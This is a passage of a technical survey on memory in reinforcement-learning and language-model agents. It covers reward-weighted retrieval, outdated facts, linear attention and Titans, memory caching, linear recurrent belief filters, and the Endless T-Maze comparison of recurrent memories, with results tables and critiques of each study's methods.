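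An agent can learn from rewards which memories help. *MemRL* (2026) first finds candidates by similarity, then ranks them by a learned value, which estimates the reward that follows when the agent uses that memory. *MemQ* (2026) compared different mixtures of similarity and learned value. On LiveCodeBench, a programming test, the final success rate was 55.00% with similarity alone, 52.86% with value alone, and 61.79% with a weight of 0.6 on similarity and 0.4 on value. On BFCL, which tests calling software functions, the best mixture reversed these weights. Similarity and learned value therefore work best together, in a balance that depends on the task.

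Shen, Dai and Chen (2026), in *Breaking Feedback-Blindness*, bring reward into attention itself. They call retrieval feedback-blind if it depends only on observations. Suppose an agent searches a dark room twice and visits the same cells in the same order, but finds the reward in a different cell each time. Attention based on positions alone would retrieve the same thing in both cases. Their Utility-Augmented Transformer (UAT) computes a vector $g_j$ from the action and reward just before observation $j$ and uses it to change that observation's key:

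$$\tilde k_j=\left(W_K+\mathrm{diag}(g_j)\,W_K^{u}\right)x_j+U_K\,g_j$$

The values change in the same way, and the queries depend on a running average of recent feedback. If the feedback vectors are zero, UAT is an ordinary transformer. UAT has no external store, so it changes only what the agent retrieves from its window.

UAT's advantage depends on the baseline. On a dark-room task with moving goals, its accuracy was up to 0.52 higher than that of a transformer without rewards. But a transformer that received the last action and reward as extra inputs scored 0.843, against UAT's 0.847. The gap was larger on a sepsis treatment task where treatment effects change. After a change, UAT chose the expert's action 59.9% of the time, compared with 44.2% for a Decision Transformer and 41.4% for the transformer with extra inputs. In the dark room, UAT's lead over the transformer without rewards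 shrank to 0.18 with noisy rewards and 0.02 with shuffled ones. Reversing the sign of every reward had little effect. Shen and colleagues conclude that UAT uses patterns in the feedback to identify current conditions, which is different from preferring memories that led to success.

*MemHarness* (Wu, Fu and colleagues, 2026) keeps the search unchanged but changes how the agent uses what it retrieves. The agent is a seven-billion-parameter language model that acts in ALFWorld, a set of text-based household tasks, and WebShop, a simulated online shop. It stores lessons from earlier episodes, each with the situation it came from, and retrieves the three most similar. Before acting, it compares each lesson's original situation with the present one and writes new guidance, or rejects the lessons altogether. The agent learns this step only from the reward for completing the task and a small bonus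 for correct formatting.

| Agent (success in %) | ALFWorld | WebShop |
|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning without memory | 76.4 | 66.1 |
| Reinforcement learning with unedited memories | 70.1 | 72.6 |
| MemHarness | 85.2 | 75.6 |
| – rewriting switched off after training | 79.6 | 74.6 |
| – memory switched off after training | 83.0 | 73.6 |

Unedited memories lowered scores in ALFWorld and raised them in WebShop. MemHarness scored highest on both, but it lost only about two points when Wu, Fu and colleagues switched off its memory, so most of its gain came from training with rewritten memories. The two-point difference is uncertain in ALFWorld because the comparison may mix two sets of episodes. In all six task categories, the paper lists identical scores for the memory-free agent on the standard test and on a test with unseen rooms.

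When Wu, Fu and colleagues replaced the recorded situations with random ones, the agent rejected 13.3% of ALFWorld memories, up from 8.7%. This is better evidence that the agent checks whether a lesson applies.

MemHarness also deletes lessons that rarely help. It scores each lesson as $(\text{successes}+1)/(\text{uses}+2)$ and removes any that the agent has retrieved at least three times and that scores below 0.3. A lesson that failed in all three uses scores 0.2 and is deleted, while one that succeeded once in three uses scores 0.4 and is kept.

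### Facts that are no longer true

A store that only adds entries keeps the old version of a fact beside the new one. *StaleBench* (2026) gives the example of a cyclist who changed teams. The old and new entries both name him, so they match a question about his current team roughly equally well. On real facts that had changed, similarity search returned the outdated version 53.0% of the time.

Some of the designs above make this harder to fix. Memorizing Transformers attach no position to retrieved entries, so the lookup itself does not mark which entries are newer. In RA-DT, an episode that earned a high reward before the goal moved keeps its high usefulness score afterwards.

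*StaleBench* compares overwriting an old fact in the store with keeping it but marking it invalid. Either way, the system must first recognise that two entries concern the same fact, which is harder when one uses a nickname or a partial name.

Finding the new version may not be enough either. *STALE* (2026), a benchmark with 400 scenarios and 1,200 questions, tests conflicts that are not stated outright in any entry. Models that recognised a memory as outdated did not always act on the update, and they often accepted questions that presupposed the old fact. Resolving conflicts when information was stored improved results substantially.

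## Titans and linear attention: a fixed-size memory built into the layers

A searchable store lets an agent postpone the choice of what to keep, but the store grows with every step. Linear attention instead adds the key and value of each past token to a single fixed-size matrix, and later tokens read that matrix rather than searching the past.

### Turning the sum over the past into a matrix

In ordinary attention, the weight on a past token $i$ comes from $\exp(q_t^\top k_i)$. This number depends on the query and the key together, so the layer has to keep every old key and compute the number anew for each query. Linear attention replaces it with $\phi(k_i)^\top\phi(q_t)$, where $\phi$ is a simple function that acts on each vector separately. The query is then the same factor in every term and moves out of the sum:

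$$o_t=\frac{\sum_{i\le t}v_i\,\phi(k_i)^\top\phi(q_t)}{\sum_{i\le t}\phi(k_i)^\top\phi(q_t)}=\frac{M_t\,\phi(q_t)}{z_t^\top\phi(q_t)},\qquad M_t=M_{t-1}+v_t\,\phi(k_t)^\top,\quad z_t=z_{t-1}+\phi(k_t)$$

Each new token updates the matrix $M_t$ and the vector $z_t$ once, and the layer can then forget the token. Behrouz, Zhong and Mirrokni (2024), in *Titans*, give the barest form, without $\phi$ or the denominator:

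$$M_t=M_{t-1}+v_t k_t^\top,\qquad o_t=M_t\,q_t$$

For vectors of width $d$, this takes on the order of $d^2$ operations per token, however many tokens came before. The matrix contains as many numbers as the keys and values of $d/2$ tokens, so at width 64 it takes up the same space as a cache of 32 tokens.

### Three associations in two dimensions

Stored items interfere with each other because the memory has a constant size. Suppose keys have two components and each value is a single number, 1 for "up" and −1 for "down", so the matrix has one row. Writing the first two associations in the table below gives $M=(1,-1)$, which returns the right value for both keys. Writing the third changes $M$ to $(1.6,-0.2)$.

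| Key | Stored value | Answer after two writes | Answer after three writes | Answer if the third write uses the delta rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 1 | 1 | 1.6 | 1.72 |
| (0, 1) | −1 | −1 | −0.2 | −0.04 |
| (0.6, 0.8) | 1 | – | 0.8 | 1 |

The "down" is almost gone. No matrix of this size could store all three associations, because the third key is 0.6 times the first plus 0.8 times the second. A matrix that returns the correct values for the first two must therefore return 0.6 − 0.8 = −0.2 for the third.

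In $d$ dimensions, at most $d$ keys can be perpendicular to each other, so plain addition cannot recall more than $d$ arbitrary associations exactly. Keys that point in random directions interfere sooner. With $n$ such keys and values of 1 or −1, the interference has a standard deviation of about $\sqrt{n/d}$. When $d = 64$, this standard deviation is about as large as the stored value after 64 associations and about four times as large after 1,000.

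Behrouz and colleagues call this problem memory overflow. One remedy is a forget gate, which shrinks the old matrix before each write. Another is the delta rule, which writes only the difference between the new value and what the matrix already returns for that key:

$$M_t=M_{t-1}+\left(v_t-M_{t-1}k_t\right)k_t^\top$$

For keys of length one, this makes the newest answer exact, but in the example it makes the older answers even less accurate. Gated DeltaNet, a recent design, uses both remedies.

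### State-space layers and Infini-attention

State-space layers, best known from the Mamba models, keep a vector instead of a matrix. Zhao, Eberhard and colleagues (2026), in *Why Linear Recurrent Memory Works in Partially Observable Reinforcement Learning*, write the general form as

$$z_t=A(x_t)\,z_{t-1}+\phi(x_t)$$

where $x_t$ is the current input and $\phi$ now stands for any nonlinear encoder. In earlier versions the matrix $A$ was fixed. In Mamba it depends on the input, so the layer can hold its state through irrelevant tokens and overwrite it when something important arrives. A GRU can do this too, but it applies nonlinear functions to its old state and has to work through a sequence in order. Without those functions, a graphics card can compute many steps in parallel during training.

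Infini-attention, which Google researchers proposed in 2024, combines linear attention with the segments of Transformer-XL. It applies ordinary attention inside each segment and adds the segment's keys and values to one matrix per attention head. A learned gate then mixes the ordinary attention output with what the head retrieves from the matrix.

### Titans: a memory that trains while it runs

The delta rule is a step of gradient descent on the squared error $\|Mk_t-v_t\|^2$. Titans extends this idea by replacing the matrix with a small neural network $\mathcal M$ and training it on every incoming token, even after the rest of the model is finished. The loss is the network's error in predicting the token's value from its key, and the updates are

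$$\ell(\mathcal M;x_t)=\|\mathcal M(k_t)-v_t\|^2$$

$$S_t=\eta_t S_{t-1}-\theta_t\nabla\ell(\mathcal M_{t-1};x_t),\qquad \mathcal M_t=(1-\alpha_t)\mathcal M_{t-1}+S_t$$

To read the memory, the layer feeds a query through the network without changing its weights. The three gates $\eta_t$, $\theta_t$ and $\alpha_t$ depend on the current token:

- The gradient $\nabla\ell$ measures surprise. If the network already predicts the value, the gradient is near zero and almost nothing new enters the memory. The gate $\theta_t$ scales this term.
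- The momentum $S_t$ carries earlier surprise forward. Behrouz and colleagues added it because the tokens after a surprising event may matter although they are not surprising themselves.
- The forget gate $\alpha_t$ shrinks all the weights. At 0 the network keeps its contents, and at 1 it loses them.

Ordinary training, the outer loop, adjusts the gates and the matrices that produce keys, values and queries. The memory's own weights change in an inner loop that runs during both training and use, an approach called test-time training. The program computes the gradients for a whole chunk of tokens from the weights as they were before that chunk, so that it can process the tokens in parallel.

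Titans combines this memory with a short attention window, and Behrouz and colleagues tried three arrangements. In "memory as a context", the model queries the memory with the current segment and puts the results in front of that segment. The model then uses attention to select which results to use, and writes the attention output to the memory. "Memory as a gate" runs the memory and a sliding attention window in parallel and mixes their outputs. "Memory as a layer" stacks one on top of the other.

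### What Titans achieved on text

Behrouz and colleagues trained models of up to 760 million parameters. On question-answering and completion tests, the largest Titans averaged 52.5%, compared with 48.6% for a transformer of the same size. The memory had a clearer effect in a test that hides a number in 16,000 tokens of irrelevant text. The memory module retrieved the number 80.2% of the time without any attention, and 97.4% when it supplied context for attention. Mamba-2 scored 0.0%, and DeltaNet, which uses the delta rule without a forget gate, scored 5.4%.

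Removing one part at a time showed what the memory depends on:

| Version | Perplexity (lower is better) | Long-context accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Memory module alone | 27.01 | 92.7 |
| – used as a context for attention | 26.67 | 98.0 |
| – a matrix instead of a deeper network | 28.49 | 85.3 |
| – without momentum | 28.98 | 87.1 |
| – without forgetting | 29.04 | 85.6 |

In the first version of the paper, posted on 31 December 2024, Behrouz and colleagues reported that Titans scales beyond two million tokens with higher accuracy than its baselines. In the abstract published at NeurIPS a year later, they claimed only that it is effective compared to baselines and can scale to larger contexts. *ATLAS* (2025), a follow-up by some of the same researchers, measures surprise over a window of tokens, because a single token's surprise is a poor guide to whether a longer event is worth storing.

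Di Nepi, Siciliano and Silvestri (2025), in *Titans Revisited*, rebuilt the architecture from its description because Google had released no code. The description left several choices open, such as whether predictions should use every chunk or only the last one. Their models were small and split the input into chunks of 32 to 128 tokens. In a film recommendation task, adding the memory raised the mean reciprocal rank, which is 1 if the right film always comes first, from 0.34 to 0.44. BERT4Rec, a transformer that processed each viewing history whole, scored 0.45. The memory therefore made up for most of the performance lost to chunking, but the model did no better than one with attention over the full history.

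Di Nepi and colleagues also froze the rest of the model and let the memory weights learn from new text for 50 passes. This tested whether the memory can accumulate general skill, which is harder than recalling a fact from earlier in the same text. Accuracy hardly changed, and with further passes it slowly fell. They suspect that the frozen key and value matrices no longer suited the memory as it changed.

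### Titan-Llama: adding the memory to a finished model

Pan and Behrouz (2026), in *Titan-Llama*, attached such memories to Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, a small pretrained language model, without changing its weights. They start from the fact that attention splits exactly into two parts:

$$O=\lambda\,O_{\text{hist}}+(1-\lambda)\,O_{\text{local}}$$

Here $O_{\text{local}}$ is attention over the current segment, $O_{\text{hist}}$ is attention over everything before it, and $\lambda$ is the share of the softmax weight on the older tokens. Titan-Llama computes the local part as usual, replaces the historical part with output read from the memory, and predicts $\lambda$ with a small added layer. The added parts have 17 million parameters, about 1% of the total.

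Pan and Behrouz converted only the first four layers and left full attention in the others. In a second test, they limited the later layers to a local window as well.

| Model (accuracy in %) | QuALITY | LongHealth |
|---|---|---|
| Full attention everywhere | 43.3 | 54.3 |
| First four layers segmented, no memory | 23.9 | 14.5 |
| – with memory | 40.5 | 40.8 |
| All layers restricted to local windows, no memory | 26.8 | 15.8 |
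| – with memory | 35.2 | 32.3 |

QuALITY asks four-option multiple-choice questions about long texts, so 23.9% is no better than guessing. In the main configuration, the memory recovered most of the loss on QuALITY. But later layers could still attend to every earlier token, so a correct answer doesn't show that the fact came through the memory. The second test removed that access, and scores fell well below those of the main configuration. On tests of exact recall, the model could no longer reliably retrieve facts from earlier segments, with or without the memory. The memory seems to preserve the gist of a long text better than its details.

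The savings are also partial. With five layers converted, the model read long prompts over 20% faster and used 24% less memory during generation. But the cache in the unconverted layers still grows, and peak memory use while reading a prompt was higher than with full attention.

### Memory Caching: saving old states

A recurrent memory overwrites its state as it goes, but a program can save copies. Behrouz, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Memory Caching*, store the memory at the end of every segment and let later tokens read all the stored copies along with the current one:

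$$y_t=\gamma_t^{(s)}\mathcal M_t^{(s)}(q_t)+\sum_{i=1}^{s-1}\gamma_t^{(i)}\mathcal M^{(i)}(q_t)$$

In this formula, $s$ is the current segment, $\mathcal M^{(i)}$ is the memory saved after segment $i$, and the weight $\gamma_t^{(i)}$ reflects how well the current token matches the average of the tokens in segment $i$. If the weights were all equal and the memories were matrices, the saved copies would add up to one matrix, and the model would be back to a fixed-size memory.

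Memory Caching resembles HCAM in finding old chunks by their average, but it keeps a compressed version of each chunk instead of every step. Like HCAM, a sparse variant reads only the best-matching compressed chunks.

With one segment for the whole text, this is an ordinary recurrent model, and with one segment per token it comes close to full attention. In between, shorter segments improve recall but require more computation. The memory also no longer has a fixed size, because it grows with the number of segments. A $d\times d$ matrix takes as much space as the keys and values of $d/2$ tokens, so a saved matrix is smaller than an ordinary cache only if the segment is longer than $d/2$ tokens.

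| Test | Transformer | Titans memory | Titans memory with caching |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden number, 16,000 tokens (%) | 94.2 | 75.4 | 88.2 |
| Hidden random identifier, 16,000 tokens (%) | 40.8 | 21.2 | 32.2 |
| Average over six retrieval datasets (%) | 41.0 | 31.8 | 40.5 |

On average, caching closed most of the gap in recall between the Titans memory and the transformer, though the transformer stayed ahead. Results varied by dataset. On FDA documents cut to 16,000 tokens, caching closed only about half the gap, with the transformer scoring 71.0%, the Titans memory 32.5%, and the Titans memory with caching 52.6%.

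### Hybrid language models

*Memory Caching* also offers an explanation for why many designers stack recurrent layers and full-attention layers in one model. In a simplified case, a recurrent layer followed by full attention is equivalent to saving the recurrent state after every token. The attention layer can then look up any earlier state, including those the recurrent layer has since overwritten.

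Several open-weight language models use such a mixture. Zhoubian and colleagues classify Jamba (2024) as a hybrid of state-space and attention blocks, and describe the main mechanism of Kimi Linear (2025), from the Chinese lab Moonshot, as a gated form of the delta rule. Kimi Linear has three such layers for each layer of full attention. Alibaba's Qwen3-Next, also from 2025, uses the same ratio with Gated DeltaNet layers. In both models, only a quarter of the layers need a cache that grows with the text, so the total cache grows about a quarter as fast as it would with full attention in every layer.

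### When a linear memory can track a hidden state

The experiments so far used text. For agents, Zhao and colleagues ask what a linear memory can represent in principle. They start from the belief state, as in the example of the four squares, and take the logarithm of its update rule. Up to a constant that a softmax removes, the logarithms $w_k$ after step $k$ are

$$w_k=\log\left(T\exp(w_{k-1})\right)+\log\left(E^\top y_k\right)$$

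The matrix $T$ contains the probabilities of moving from one state to another. The last term gives the log-probability of the latest observation $y_k$ in each state. The first term is nonlinear because it takes the logarithm of a sum.

Now suppose that every state leads to exactly one next state and that no two states lead to the same one. An agent that moves one position clockwise around a ring at each step is an example. The matrix $T$ then only shuffles the probabilities, so it is a permutation matrix $P$, and taking logarithms before or after the shuffle makes no difference:

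$$w_k=P\,w_{k-1}+\log\left(E^\top y_k\right)$$

This is a linear recurrent memory, and a softmax over $w_k$ gives the exact belief state. For example, if two states alternate and a sensor is right nine times in ten, each reading adds or subtracts $\ln 9\approx2.2$ from the log-odds. Three readings that agree with the same sequence add up to 6.6, a probability of 99.9%.

If the environment departs from this pattern with a small probability $\varepsilon$, old evidence can become wrong. The proposed filter therefore fades it:

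$$w_k=(1-\delta)\,P\,w_{k-1}+\delta\log\left(E^\top y_k\right)$$

A large $\delta$ lets the filter react quickly to an unexpected move but makes it sensitive to noisy observations. Zhao and colleagues prove that with a suitable $\delta$, the long-run probability of naming the wrong state shrinks in proportion to $\varepsilon\log(1/\varepsilon)$, the same rate as the best possible filter. When transitions depend on the agent's actions, the matrix $P$ changes with each action.

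The test was a small game with 12 positions on a ring, in which the agent sees only which of four beacons appears strongest. It has to stay on goal positions and avoid traps, and each move may slip or overshoot. An agent that received the fading filter's output learned quickly. The exact log-belief made training slow and unstable because its values grew more and more negative, much as RSM-R's summaries drifted when it added to them instead of overwriting them. Passing the exact log-belief through a softmax gave the best results. Agents that had to learn their linear memory from scratch did worse. One with a standard state-space layer needed 256 hidden numbers to match a learned version of the filter that used 12.

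The theory applies only under narrow conditions. Its memory needs one number for every state of the environment, which is infeasible for a robot that sees through a camera. In environments with actions, every action must be close to a permutation of the states. A wall violates this condition, because an agent that pushes against it ends up in the same place as one that has just arrived there. The proofs show that a good linear memory exists, but not that training will find it.

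### Complex-valued memories

A permutation matrix never changes the length of a vector, so a state can pass through it any number of times without fading or growing. Bhethanabhotla, Gavves and Biedenkapp (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning with Complex (valued) Memories*, use a much larger class of matrices with this property, the unitary matrices, which have complex numbers as entries. The agent's hidden state also consists of complex numbers and follows

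$$h_{t+1}=\sigma\left(U h_t+V x_t\right)$$

where $U$ is unitary, $V$ maps the input $x_t$ into the hidden space, and $\sigma$ can shrink or enlarge each component but keeps its angle.

Bhethanabhotla and colleagues replaced the GRU in a standard reinforcement learning agent with three versions of this memory and left the rest of the agent unchanged. The seven tasks included a T-Maze with a 75-step corridor, simulated walking without position readings, and Craftax, a survival game in which the agent had to remember its inventory. In Craftax and in RockSample, where a rover judges the quality of rocks from noisy sensor readings, agents with the new memories earned up to two to three times the reward of the baselines. But a matrix that preserves length doesn't let old information fade. The filter of Zhao and colleagues suggests that keeping old information suits environments with little randomness,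 since in others old evidence should fade.

### Titans as an agent's memory

Waide and Lieck ran the most direct test of Titans in decision tasks. Their Decision Titan is a Decision Transformer with a Titans memory in the second of its three layers and an attention window of five steps. It solved a minimal T-Maze with a cue six steps before the turn, while a Decision Transformer with the same window did no better than chance.

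Waide and Lieck then built the X-Maze, in which the agent receives up to ten instructions, each of which can be any of ten kinds, waits, and then has to repeat them in order. Decision Titan repeated them perfectly after waits of 100 steps, 20 times its window, but only if each instruction came with a number and the same number appeared when it was time to repeat that instruction. When the agent got just one signal to start repeating, it got about four of the ten right. The memory looks up values by key, so the agent can retrieve an instruction only if its current input produces a key similar to the one stored with that instruction.

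The agent also depended on luck to learn the task. As in ELMUR, no gradient passes between chunks, so the loss at recall cannot train the network to store an instruction. Waide and Lieck conclude that training picks up traces that happen to survive. Running several small memory networks in parallel gave the agent more chances for a trace to survive, and with four it reached a perfect score sooner than with one at every waiting length.

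With waits of up to 50 steps, all runs with momentum learned the task. None without it did until Waide and Lieck extended the training by a fifth, after which two succeeded. In successful runs, one of the parallel memories kept its momentum gate near 0.95. In the run they describe in detail, the forget gate was about 0.3, so a plain write would retain only $0.7^{21}$, or 0.06%, of its strength at recall, 21 updates later. Momentum adds the same write to the weights again at each update. If the gates are constant and nothing interferes, the write grows to about 2.5 times its original strength after five updates and is still at 1.3 times its original strength after 21. Waide and Lieck think this build-up explains why some agents succeeded after long waits but failed after shorter ones.

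The agents trained on waits of 96 to 100 steps still scored perfectly at 175 steps but failed at around 200. The forget gate probably didn't cause this, because the two agents that had learned without momentum forgot far less per update and declined in the same way. Waide and Lieck suspect that the updates themselves are the cause, since every chunk slightly changes all the weights, even when there is nothing to store. ELMUR, which changes only one slot per segment, remembered for far longer in the simpler T-Maze. Waide and Lieck did not test ELMUR and these agents on the same task, but they think the most promising next step is a test-time memory that changes only a few of its entries at a time.

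## Endless T-Maze: can a memory replace what is no longer true?

A memory that hardly changes between writes does well in a maze with a single cue, but that doesn't show it can take in a second cue that contradicts the first. *ALER* (Shchendrigin, Cherepanov and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes retention from rewriting by how an observation affects the answer that would be correct if the agent had to decide now. An observation calls for retention if it leaves that answer unchanged, and for rewriting if it sets the answer to a value that doesn't depend on the old one. In a third case, experience fusion, the new answer depends on the old one, as with a sign that reverses the agent's instruction.

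After the first observation in the Passive T-Maze, an agent only has to retain what it saw, so Cherepanov and colleagues' ELMUR could solve it with frozen memory slots. Shchendrigin and colleagues built the Endless T-Maze in their earlier paper on memory retention to test whether an agent can replace information that is no longer true.

### Corridors and cubes

Endless T-Maze joins several T-Mazes end to end. At the start of each corridor, the agent sees a cue for left or right, which replaces the previous cue and disappears after one step. The agent also observes how far along the corridor it is. The reward is 1 for a correct turn, −1 for a wrong turn and −0.01 for every other step. There are 1, 3, 5 or 10 corridors, whose lengths are either fixed at 5 or 10 steps or random up to one of those limits. An episode succeeds only if the agent gets through every corridor.

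An agent that guesses succeeds in one episode in eight with three corridors and one in 1,024 with ten. An agent that never replaced its first cue would do little better, succeeding in one episode in 512 with ten corridors. But the task requires remembering only one bit at a time, for about ten steps. If corridor lengths were fixed, truncation would help, because a window just long enough to reach the current cue would already have dropped the previous one.

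At the two harder levels of Color-Cubes, three coloured cubes lie on a 5 × 5 grid, and the agent has to fetch three of them in turn, each named by its colour. It sees every cube's colour and position when a new target is announced, and then has to work from memory. At each step, with a probability of 0.3, one of the other cubes jumps to a random cell and the agent gets an update. The update shows positions and colours at the Medium level but only positions at the Extreme level, where the agent has to work out which cube moved by comparing the update with the map it remembers. The Trivial level has one cube and one target, so the agent never has to revise what it remembers.

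### Four ways to treat old information

Three of the four memories in the comparison multiply their old contents by a factor and add something new. These three differ in where the factor comes from.

- **LSTM.** The cell state follows $c_t=f_t\,c_{t-1}+i_t\tanh(\dots)$. The forget gate $f_t$ and the input gate $i_t$ are numbers between 0 and 1 that the network computes from the current observation and its own previous output. It can learn to hold $f_t$ near 1 along the corridor and drop it to near 0 when a new cue appears.
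- **Fast and Forgetful Memory (FFM).** Morad, Liwicki and colleagues (2023), in *Reinforcement Learning with Fast and Forgetful Memory*, use $S_t=\gamma\odot S_{t-1}+x_t$, where the symbol $\odot$ multiplies entry by entry. Training sets the decay rates $\gamma$, but they are then the same at every step, whatever the agent sees. A gate controls what enters the memory, and no gate controls what leaves it. Morad and colleagues did this on purpose, because they suspected that blending survives bad training updates better than deletion.
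- **Stable Hadamard Memory (SHM).** Le, Do and colleagues (2024), in *Stable Hadamard Memory*, use $M_t=C_t\odot M_{t-1}+U_t$ with $C_t=1+\tanh(\theta_t\otimes v(x_t))$. The entries of this calibration matrix lie between 0, which erases, and 2, which strengthens, and they depend on the current input.
- **GTrXL.** Its cache, here of the last 100 steps, keeps old cues beside the new one, so attention has to pick the latest.

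Shchendrigin and colleagues write that SHM lacks an explicit forgetting mechanism, but its calibration matrix is meant to erase entries. Le and colleagues show the matrix bringing unneeded entries close to zero in a colour-matching task. A more likely weakness is that SHM draws the vector $\theta_t$ at random at every step from 128 learned candidates, to keep the training signal stable. The same cue can therefore erase an entry at one step and strengthen it at another, unless training brings the candidates into agreement.

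### Fixed and random corridors

Shchendrigin and colleagues trained every agent for two million steps in each setting. They report ten runs per setting, each tested on 100 episodes. These are the success rates with corridors of up to ten steps:

| Corridors | Guessing | LSTM | FFM | SHM | GTrXL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, fixed length | 0.50 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.84 | 0.43 |
| 3, fixed | 0.13 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.93 | 0.17 |
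| 5, fixed | 0.03 | 0.69 | 1.00 | 0.52 | 0.19 |
| 10, fixed | 0.00 | 0.83 | 0.73 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| 1, random length | 0.50 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.91 | 0.57 |
| 3, random | 0.13 | 0.98 | 0.00 | 0.06 | 0.16 |
| 5, random | 0.03 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.04 | 0.06 |
| 10, random | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.01 |

With ten corridors of random length, the LSTM succeeded in every episode, and no other agent succeeded in more than 1% of them. With fixed lengths, FFM was as good as the LSTM. FFM had perfect scores in seven of the eight settings, and the LSTM had perfect scores in six.

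The small differences in the fixed rows mean little. The LSTM's 0.69 has a standard error of 0.31. Ten runs averaging 0.69 can have a standard error of at most about 0.15, and 0.31 is possible only with three runs or fewer. The same is true of several other entries, so one failed run may explain each dip.

A small calculation shows why random corridor lengths are harder for FFM. Suppose it stores each cue as 1 or −1 in a single number that shrinks by a factor $\gamma$ at each step. At the end of a corridor of $l$ steps, the newest cue has weight $\gamma^l$, the one before it $\gamma^{2l}$, and so on. The newest outweighs all the others together if $\gamma^l<\tfrac12$. For ten-step corridors, this holds for any $\gamma$ below 0.93, and the cue can still have almost half its strength at the junction. If some corridors are only two steps long, $\gamma$ has to be below 0.71. After a ten-step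 corridor, the cue then has at most about 3% of its strength left, so the network has to read signals that vary widely in size.

FFM can also learn a filter that picks out whatever arrived a set number of steps ago. In a task where the agent had to repeat the observation from 32 steps earlier, Morad and colleagues found that the part of the model that selects actions had learned a decay that made traces last 32 steps. Such a filter works perfectly when every corridor is the same length, but it doesn't help when lengths vary.

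In *Can recurrent neural networks warp time?*, Tallec and Ollivier (2018) put this in general terms. A recurrent network with a constant forgetting rate can adapt to data that has been slowed down evenly. If the data speeds up and slows down irregularly, the rate has to change with the input, and they show that this requirement leads to a gate much like the LSTM's.

### The gate experiment

Shchendrigin and colleagues conclude that an agent probably needs learned, adaptive forgetting to rewrite its memory. To test the role of gates, they replaced the LSTM with a GRU, which has two gates instead of three, and with a plain recurrent network, which has none. They trained the agents on a fixed number and length of corridors, then tested them on other numbers and lengths. The plain network succeeded in only a few settings. The GRU handled other numbers of corridors and, to a limited degree, other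 lengths. The LSTM handled other lengths best.

This result supports gates in general, but it doesn't isolate the effect of forgetting. A plain recurrent network passes its whole state through a nonlinear function at every step, so it has trouble keeping a cue as well as replacing one. The GRU differs from the LSTM in several ways besides how it forgets. A direct test would remove only the forget gate from an LSTM, but the paper doesn't include one.

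### Failures that have nothing to do with rewriting

GTrXL succeeded about half the time with a single corridor, no better than guessing, although the cue was always in its cache. A single corridor requires no rewriting, so GTrXL's low scores with more corridors can't show that cached attention is bad at rewriting. Shchendrigin and colleagues suspect that GTrXL trains unstably when rewards are rare. Ni and colleagues' transformers did better in far longer mazes.

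In the same experiment, with every corridor fixed at five steps, GTrXL succeeded in 17% of episodes with three corridors, 4% with five and 61% with ten. An agent that guessed would almost never get through ten corridors, so in some of these runs GTrXL had learned to follow each new cue. If its weakness were replacing old cues in memory, ten corridors should have been the hardest setting. Episodes with ten corridors may have been easier to learn from because they contain more rewards.

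The agents also received very different amounts of training. According to the published settings, the LSTM collected 2,048 steps between rounds of training and made about 39,000 weight updates in total, while FFM and SHM collected 65,536 steps between rounds and made about 1,500 updates. Each FFM and SHM update used more data, but the LSTM made about 26 times as many updates, so it is unclear whether FFM could not learn the random corridors or had only begun to.

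### A model without a forget gate

In the follow-up paper, Shchendrigin and colleagues test the conclusion more directly by running S5, a state-space model with a fixed transition matrix and no forget gate. S5 scored 1.00 in all eight settings with random lengths and in six of the eight fixed settings, and 0.80 with a single fixed corridor. This task therefore does not require a forget gate. S5 had six million training steps and about 22,000 weight updates, so the comparison with FFM still does not separate the effects of architecture and training.

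They also tested the Differentiable Neural Computer, a 2016 design that learns to erase and write entries in an external memory. It scored perfectly with one corridor of fixed length, but 0.02 or less in every other setting, including a single corridor of random length. An agent that reached the junction there and guessed would score 0.50, so the Differentiable Neural Computer apparently often failed to turn at all. Its results are therefore not a good test of learned erasing either.

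ALER, the agent that the follow-up proposes, combines an LSTM with ten memory slots. Much like ELMUR, it blends a new vector into the slots at every step, but its network chooses a blending factor for each slot. The network computes these factors, which add up to one, from the new vector and the slots' current contents, and added noise pushes them towards a single slot. A factor close to 1 replaces nearly all of a slot's old contents in one step. ALER scored 1.00 in 15 of the 16 settings and 0.82 in the other.

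The LSTM was worse at keeping cues for longer than it had in training. After training on ten corridors of ten steps, it succeeded less than half the time with 20-step corridors and never with 30-step ones, while ALER still scored 1.00. A forget gate that is slightly too low could cause this, because the information lost at each step would do no harm in training but add up in a longer corridor, like the leakage from RATE's memory tokens.

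Probes of a trained ALER agent further weaken the link between rewriting and forgetting. At the junction of a 50-step corridor, a linear probe decoded the current cue from the LSTM state perfectly and the previous corridor's cue with 98% accuracy. The agent had kept the outdated cue in its memory and learned which of the two to act on, which a transformer with an unedited cache could in principle learn too.

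A related benchmark in the same paper, Rune T-Maze, provides some evidence that a memory can replace what is no longer true. Its corridor contains signs that invert the cue, cancel the next sign or restore the original cue. After Shchendrigin and colleagues retuned every agent, GTrXL scored between 0.92 and 1.00 on the five versions of this task, and the LSTM scored between 0.78 and 1.00. All these scores are somewhat optimistic because the researchers chose the best saved version of each agent using the same 100 episodes they report.

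### Zero on the harder cube tasks

In Color-Cubes, every agent scored 0.00 at both the Medium and Extreme levels. Shchendrigin and colleagues suggest that these memories fail when simply forgetting is not enough, but the published rules don't quite fit this explanation. The target cube never jumps while the agent is looking for it, and the agent sees all the cubes again when the next target is announced. At the Medium level, the agent can therefore ignore every jump and remember only the target's position, one of 25 cells, which takes less than five bits. The same shortcut works at the Extreme level if the new view includes colours, as the general description implies.

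The agents may instead have failed to learn the movements, or to ignore the stream of updates, in two million steps. The LSTM succeeded 52% of the time at the Trivial level, where the other three memories succeeded 100% of the time. Every agent scored zero on the harder levels, so the benchmark can't show which memory is best at revising a map.

### Memories the benchmark left out

The comparison includes no transformer with memory tokens or a bank of slots. The closest evidence comes from *Remember Less, Adapt Longer*, where Recurrent Summary Memory adapted better than the other memories after a hidden change of room but often failed to find the new door.

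Judging by their designs, RATE and ELMUR may have different difficulties. RATE's valve uses the old memory to select among new vectors, which may favour those that resemble the outdated cue. ELMUR would write a new cue into the next slot in its rotation and leave the old one in place, so the agent would have to tell the two cues apart by their timestamps. If a corridor were shorter than a segment, both cues could also end up in the same write. RATE and ELMUR learn from recorded episodes, whereas the agents in Endless T-Maze learn by trial and error, so a fair comparison would need recordings of a player that follows each new cue.

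## Language-model agents that summarise their own transcripts

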